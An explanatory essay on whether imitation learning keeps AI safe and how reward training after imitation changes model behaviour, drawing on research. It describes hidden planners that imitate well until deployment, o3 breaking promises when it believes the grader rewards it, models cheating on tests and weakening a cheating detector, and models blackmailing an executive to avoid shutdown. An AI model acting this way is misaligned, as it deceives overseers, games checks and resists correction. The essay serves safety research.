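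Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. How tightly divergence must be limited to prevent near-maximal reward depends on how simple the goal and the new event are, rather than on how much the imitator has seen of the person. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues worry about near-maximal reward because an agent might achieve it by taking control of the reward itself.

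They also tested the idea with Mixtral, an openly published language model. The RL policy played a teacher and received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model for the KL limit. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing and kept earning the neutral reward. Most of the teacher's divergence came from starting the silence. With a limit of 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

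Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the argument predicts. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence, so a small divergence per token offers little reassurance. The experiment doesn't test every step of the argument, since Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor and silence was not a simple plan for maximising reward in general.

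"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes measuring a policy's divergence from an imitator that asks for help. If a correct model of the person being imitated is among the imitator's leading models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The policy is then at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator. The paper summarises the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It offers no practical way to build such an imitator, and predicts that the method would limit how far the system can exceed human ability.

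### What each proposal needs from training

Developers already use versions of several of these ideas, but often without the part that the safety argument needs.

| Proposal | What training has to provide | Nearest current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | A final stage that only matches records of people | Robots trained by cloning, before they practise with rewards |
| Meeting halfway | Demonstrators who stay within the machine's abilities | Workers who handle objects with wearable pincers instead of fingers |
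| Amplification | People who solve problems with the current model, and a new model that copies their joint answers | AlphaGo Zero copies its own search, but without people |
| Imitator that asks | Rival models of the person, and the person on call | Experts who take over from practising robots, though the expert decides when |
| Quantilizer | A trusted set of human actions, and a limit on total selection | Moonshot's fine-tuning on successful attempts, though these are the model's own |
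| RL with a KL penalty | A fixed model of people, and a limit on total divergence | InstructGPT's penalty; Kimi K2.5 measures from a model that keeps changing |

### Would a very capable imitator be safe?

All of these proposals assume that a system trained to imitate people won't develop dangerous aims of its own. David Krueger questioned this in his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a system that predicts their decisions well will probably learn to plan too, but it may not plan exactly as they do. For example, it might learn to plan without a time limit when the person it imitates plans only a limited time ahead. Gaining power could be useful to such a planner for almost any purpose. Krueger was uncertain how much this mattered, and noted that small errors in copying a person might be harmless.

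Cohen and Hutter reply that a capable imitator should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, since even very thorough people don't try to take over the world before starting a task. They add that an imitator has to fit its whole dataset, and that a rule in which people plan like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few is needlessly complicated.

This reply is good where the data include people turning down long-term advantages. A manager who could read a colleague's email but doesn't is evidence against the unlimited planner. The reply is weaker for situations that no demonstrator has faced, because both kinds of planner may fit the records equally well. In discussion, Krueger has suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits, which would create a dangerous period during training.

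The deceptive alignment argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce a network containing a hidden planner with its own goal. The planner would understand that training changes the network whenever the network imitates badly, so it would imitate well until deployment and then pursue its goal. The network's training record would look the same as an honest imitator's.

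Cohen and Hutter first reply that a hidden planner could help predict people while treating each computation as complete in itself, without modeling a world that continues after the current prediction. They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. The network must already contain something that works out what a person would do, and the planner's only contribution during training is to approve the result, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore repurpose the planner's share of the network for something more useful.

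Cohen and Hutter say their second reply is not a "knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built and is harder to make when the planner and the imitator share parts. The first reply also seems weaker for language models than for imitators in general. Language models are trained on text that describes computers, AI training and deployment, so a network has to learn about a world that persists in order to predict that text. Whether the network applies that knowledge to itself is a separate question, which experiments on trained models can address more directly.

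The paper answers four other arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction needs a part that directs attention, and that this part might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter think the simplest such part would consider only effects inside the computation. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might model its data as the work of distant intelligent beings and copy their deliberate mistakes. They reply that explaining the data without the beings is simpler. A 2022 story by Gwern Branwen raises the possibility that a model will act out a tale about an AI takeover, but they reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that simulating human planning requires an ability to plan that might be used against people, and they reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out.

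Their basic argument also assumes that what people have done shows what they would do with far more power. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Cohen and Hutter, one commenter objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. Another replied that most people don't want much more power beyond a certain point, and that a good imitator wouldn't either. The first commenter guessed that at least a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could keep and spend it. A third commenter pointed out that some extremists want mass death, and that someone could train a system to imitate them.

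The first commenter still expected imitators to be safe, because they wouldn't be powerful enough to take over. This argument relies on limited power rather than human motives, so it is less reassuring if imitators can outperform the people they copy, as some chess models do, or run quickly in very large numbers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous.

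The premise that a capable imitator is accurate also has limits, because training measures accuracy on average. If an imitator gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action that people never take, its average loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat, so training does very little to remove the error. Over a million decisions, however, there is a 63% chance that the imitator will take the action at least once. A single odd action usually wouldn't matter, since taking control of the world would require a long series of coordinated actions. The errors that matter are those that change everything afterwards, like the clerk's imagined response to a flood.

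Cohen is an author of both papers, and their claims about imitators are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. Plain imitation seldom produces the unlikely behaviour, while RL can search for it and make it common. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance covers only imitators. They consider RL agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk, and want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitation learning.

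### Learning over months

A safe imitator might still be too limited to replace other systems. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this objection to a plan by Cole Wyeth, who wants to make AI safe by having it copy a trusted person as faithfully as possible. People can spend months studying a new subject and develop ideas they didn't have at the start. Byrnes argues that a model trained purely to imitate a person can copy how the person figures things out over seconds, but not over weeks or months.

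Byrnes's test case is chess. Suppose a developer trains AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, until it reaches grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500. The developer then trains a second network to imitate the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement. Byrnes is confident that the second network couldn't continue improving to a rating of 3500 without further training. Copying AlphaZero's play at one moment is easy, but he thinks the only practical way to find out what it would learn from millions more games is to run the learning process. In his March 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he makes the same objection about language models. If a developer keeps updating a model on new data, he attributes the learning to the program that does the updating rather than to imitation.

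Adding such a program could make the model more capable, but the argument that pure imitators are safe would no longer apply to it. Byrnes imagines a Pac-Man program that first imitates players who are nice to the ghosts. If it then learns from the game's score, it will soon stop being nice to them. Even without a harmful reward, new learning could damage what the model learned from people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model stores its safety training in the same weights that later learning changes.

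Wyeth answers that the system would train only to imitate, with no second objective, using better methods that keep it faithful to a person for much longer, including to how the person learns. On this view, a model that stops developing new ideas after a few hours is a poor imitation of a person who would keep developing them. Wyeth thinks a future imitator could also pass the chess test if it had the same simulator as AlphaZero and could play about as many games. It would still have to do the learning, but it would have acquired its way of learning by imitation.

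The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a model can copy a way of learning. If it can, Byrnes's objection applies to current methods rather than to imitation as such. But the data needed to train such a model would be hard to collect. A year of recordings of one person at work, about 2,000 hours, contains many examples of how that person writes an email but only one of how they change over a year. The recordings would also have to include whatever the person learned from.

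Wyeth accepts that current imitation isn't faithful enough for the plan, and that developers might build systems that improve themselves before imitation is good enough. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which sets out the plan more fully, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is making sure that the model has to predict only the person and not the outside world. That would require a carefully constructed environment in which the model is given everything about the world that affects the person's behaviour. A model pretrained on web text instead has to learn about things like ferry timetables and election results, as well as the people who wrote about them.

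## What tests show about models trained on rewards after imitation

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument doesn't cover leading language models, which train on rewards after they learn from human text. Several research groups have tested what the reward stage changes and which bad behaviors existed before it.

### Following the grader

With enough reinforcement learning, a model might learn to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards and do that, regardless of what the user asked for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one usually give the same answers.

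Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader's wishes or its developer's by giving models false beliefs about both. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in the copies' behaviour would show whose wishes the model follows. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever the examiner seemed to want.

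They applied this to an early and a late stage of one RL run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one coding test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete the task only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
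| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. Without the invented memos, the late model broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the memos didn't create the dishonesty. The late model kept its promise mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as RL went on. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against EU law, its choices changed comparatively little over the run, so RL had not just made the model more responsive to documents in general. In another experiment, the average shift towards the grader's preference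 was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version of it trained to cheat on tests.

These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI didn't release. The study also didn't compare o3 with people, so it doesn't show that RL made the model less human-like. Many people work toward whatever measure sets their bonus, and the help-desk clerk might have closed tickets unanswered if her pay had depended on closing them. The study does show that the model's honesty came to depend on a belief about scoring, and an argument based on human decency needs the model to be honest regardless of that belief.

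*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not reproduce the result. Olmo 3 probably had much less RL than o3, which could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

### Cheating that spreads

A more direct worry is that a model rewarded for cheating on tests will start to misbehave elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before the tests run. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores on unrelated tests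 of misconduct got worse. When researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time.

The remedy they found suggests why learning to cheat led to other misconduct. When they stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. This resembles the insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, in which training on the same code had no broad effect if the user had asked for insecure code. If their explanation applies here too, RL taught the model to cheat, and the link in human writing between breaking rules and worse misconduct led it to misbehave in other ways.

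MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable and told the model about the tricks beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect. Exploitable tasks are common, though. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks and supporting code during a single run. In one widely used set of programming problems, the correct solution was still in the project's version history, where a model could look it up.

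Permission to cheat seems to work less well when it comes from training documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good character. The model then went through RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents didn't stop the misconduct from spreading.

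Anthropic has since reported a case in which the damage was limited. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Richard Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find and named it Hacker Opus. It cheated on many kinds of test. It refused harmful requests unrelated to hacking or grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, as reliably as the ordinary model did. But it would agree to such requests if it was told in the prompt that its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

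Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may treat gaming a grader as part of getting through training, and so has no reason to see itself as a villain. On that account, Hacker Opus kept the character it had learned elsewhere and added a second way of behaving for graded work. This is better than general misconduct, but safety then depends on whether the model thinks its work is being graded. An agent that works unattended in a company's software, with automatic tests running on everything it writes, is in a setting that looks a lot like training.

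### Why rewards spread a habit

RL can make a habit more common without anyone rewarding the habit itself. It is enough for the habit to turn up more often in successful attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of programming problems, and in 20 of them it reasons about what the grader will check:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the grader | 12 | 8 |
| Doesn't | 32 | 48 |

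If training made the failed attempts disappear and kept the others in proportion, 12 of the remaining 44 would reason about the grader. The habit would rise from 20% to 27%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the general rule with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. In the example the covariance is 0.07, the difference between 27% and 20%. The formula has no term for why the habit accompanies success, so a harmless turn of phrase that happens to appear in good answers will spread in the same way.

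Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

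In the example, attempts that reason about the grader pass 60% of the time and the rest pass 40%, so training on one set of problems multiplies the odds of this habit by 1.5. If the habit carries over to further sets with the same pass rates, each set multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, and the model reasons about the grader in 65% of attempts after five sets and 94% after ten. A trick that works on only one kind of problem gains from only one set. Splitting the same training among more kinds of problem therefore gives each such trick less practice, while a habit that is useful everywhere gets practice from all of them.

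An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, reaches the same conclusion and states its assumptions. It assumes that reasoning about the grader raises scores on average, and that what a trained model learns about graders on one task helps on others at least as much as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that learning to do a task honestly doesn't improve the grader-focused approach to that task, which its author considers unrealistic. The van der Weij team has checked its framework on real RL runs, but confirming that the framework's accounting works is easier than showing that varied training turns the strongest models into reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because they followed one run and didn't vary its mixture of tasks.

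Imitation determines how common the habit is when training on rewards begins. If human text and demonstrations had left the habit at 2% instead of 20%, the same ten rounds would have brought it to 54%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer process. Starting with a lower rate delays a bad habit that earns rewards, but doesn't prevent it from becoming dominant.

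### Falsehoods and blackmail

Some bad behaviour appears before a model is trained on rewards. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects that many people get wrong, such as superstitions and medical myths. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect from better imitation. If 70 of every 100 writers who mention cracking knuckles say that it causes arthritis, an accurate imitator produces that claim 70% of the time.

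The gap between GPT-3 and people is consistent with imitation. The question writers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 got right, and people who publish claims about topics such as knuckle cracking aren't a random sample of people. Rewards for correct answers can reduce the errors a model learns from human writing, as a biopsy result can correct a radiologist's habit, so a model that stays close to human writing isn't always safer.

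The blackmail tests of 2025 are harder to interpret. Anthropic gave models a goal, such as serving American interests, and control of a fictional company's email. Each model then read that Kyle, an executive, was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

One explanation is that the models were continuing a familiar kind of story. In many science fiction stories, AI systems turn on the people who try to switch them off, and a prompt with a secret affair and a looming deadline resembles the start of one. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared this explanation with two others: that training for good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail, or that training for abilities such as coding had done so. They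 favour the story explanation, arguing that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar role with tools the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. A base model also misbehaved significantly less on such tests after training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AI, none of them specifically about blackmail.

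Neither result rules out a contribution from rewards. Good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misconduct fell during further RL, but they ran that RL on tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so the drop is little evidence about the coding and agentic tasks blamed in the third explanation.

A finding from the original tests also fits poorly with the story explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, but only 7% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model that was only playing out a story should have had less reason to hold back once it noticed that the situation was staged. But a model that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the examiner would like, so the gap could be another sign of sensitivity to graders. It seems safe to conclude only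 that pretraining supplied the blackmail plot and that Claude 4's later training didn't suppress it.

### Examples of good conduct

If models pick up bad conduct from what they read, developers can give them better things to read. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

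| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is plain behavioural cloning of good behaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempt it to do removed only a third of the misconduct. Examples that also gave the reasons worked much better. The last row is the most surprising, because the AI in its training conversations has no tools and nothing at stake. A user might ask whether to get around a rule for a good cause, and the model gives careful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step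 in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act and why), misconduct was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and the AI character's thoughts during them.

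Chloe Li and colleagues found something similar in two of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, they trained the models on documents explaining a set of values before showing them examples of good behaviour. In scenarios where an AI learns that it is about to be shut down, harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in the other. They didn't test whether the effect survives RL.

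Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same RL for harmlessness. The versions that were better before the RL were still better after it. That is encouraging, but this RL pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, which is the case that matters most for a model trained heavily on flawed tests.

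The imitation in these experiments is also unusual because its target is a designed character rather than a record of how people behave. A model wrote the stories and advice, guided by a document that Anthropic wrote, and the character they portray accepts being shut down more calmly than most people would accept being fired. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance rests on what real people have done, so it doesn't apply here. Developers have to show by testing that the model has taken on the character, and machine-written text can also pass on traits that nobody can see in it.

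Kutasov and colleagues found that good examples can also have a narrow effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", as if the model and the Claude character were still partly separate.

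Rewards can teach good conduct too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model given a small amount of RL on realistic conversations, which rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating. Rewarding good answers to health questions alone also reduced cheating elsewhere. A good reward seems to improve behaviour well beyond what it directly rewards, and the same broad effect makes a flawed reward dangerous. The effect of RL on a model's character therefore depends heavily on what the rewards favour.

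### Comparing finished models

Tests of finished models show that cheating is common, but they don't show where it comes from. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's hacking exercises tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

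Figures like these can't separate the effects of imitation and reward. The models differ in their pretraining text, their demonstrations, the flaws in their RL tasks and whatever their developers did to discourage cheating. One model may also have been trained to imitate another. The rates depend on the test too, since a forbidden shortcut may be easier to find in a hacking exercise than in an office task.

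Anthropic's own figures have the same weakness. According to IT之家, Kaplan noted that an automated misconduct score falls as the company's pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This could mean that better imitation improves conduct, but Kaplan added that newer models are also more aware of being evaluated, which might lower their scores without improving their behaviour.

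The effects of imitation and RL can be separated by changing one stage of training while keeping the other fixed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) did this on a small scale by giving a model two different kinds of imitation training before RL on science questions. In one case, the model copied finished answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the grading rubric. In the other, it learned by on-policy distillation, with the teacher correcting the model's own drafts. After 600 steps of RL, only the first model had learned to gain marks by praising its own work. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for remarks about how correct or complete they were, compared with 1.7% of the second model's. When the judge regraded the flagged answers and gave no credit for such remarks alone, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.
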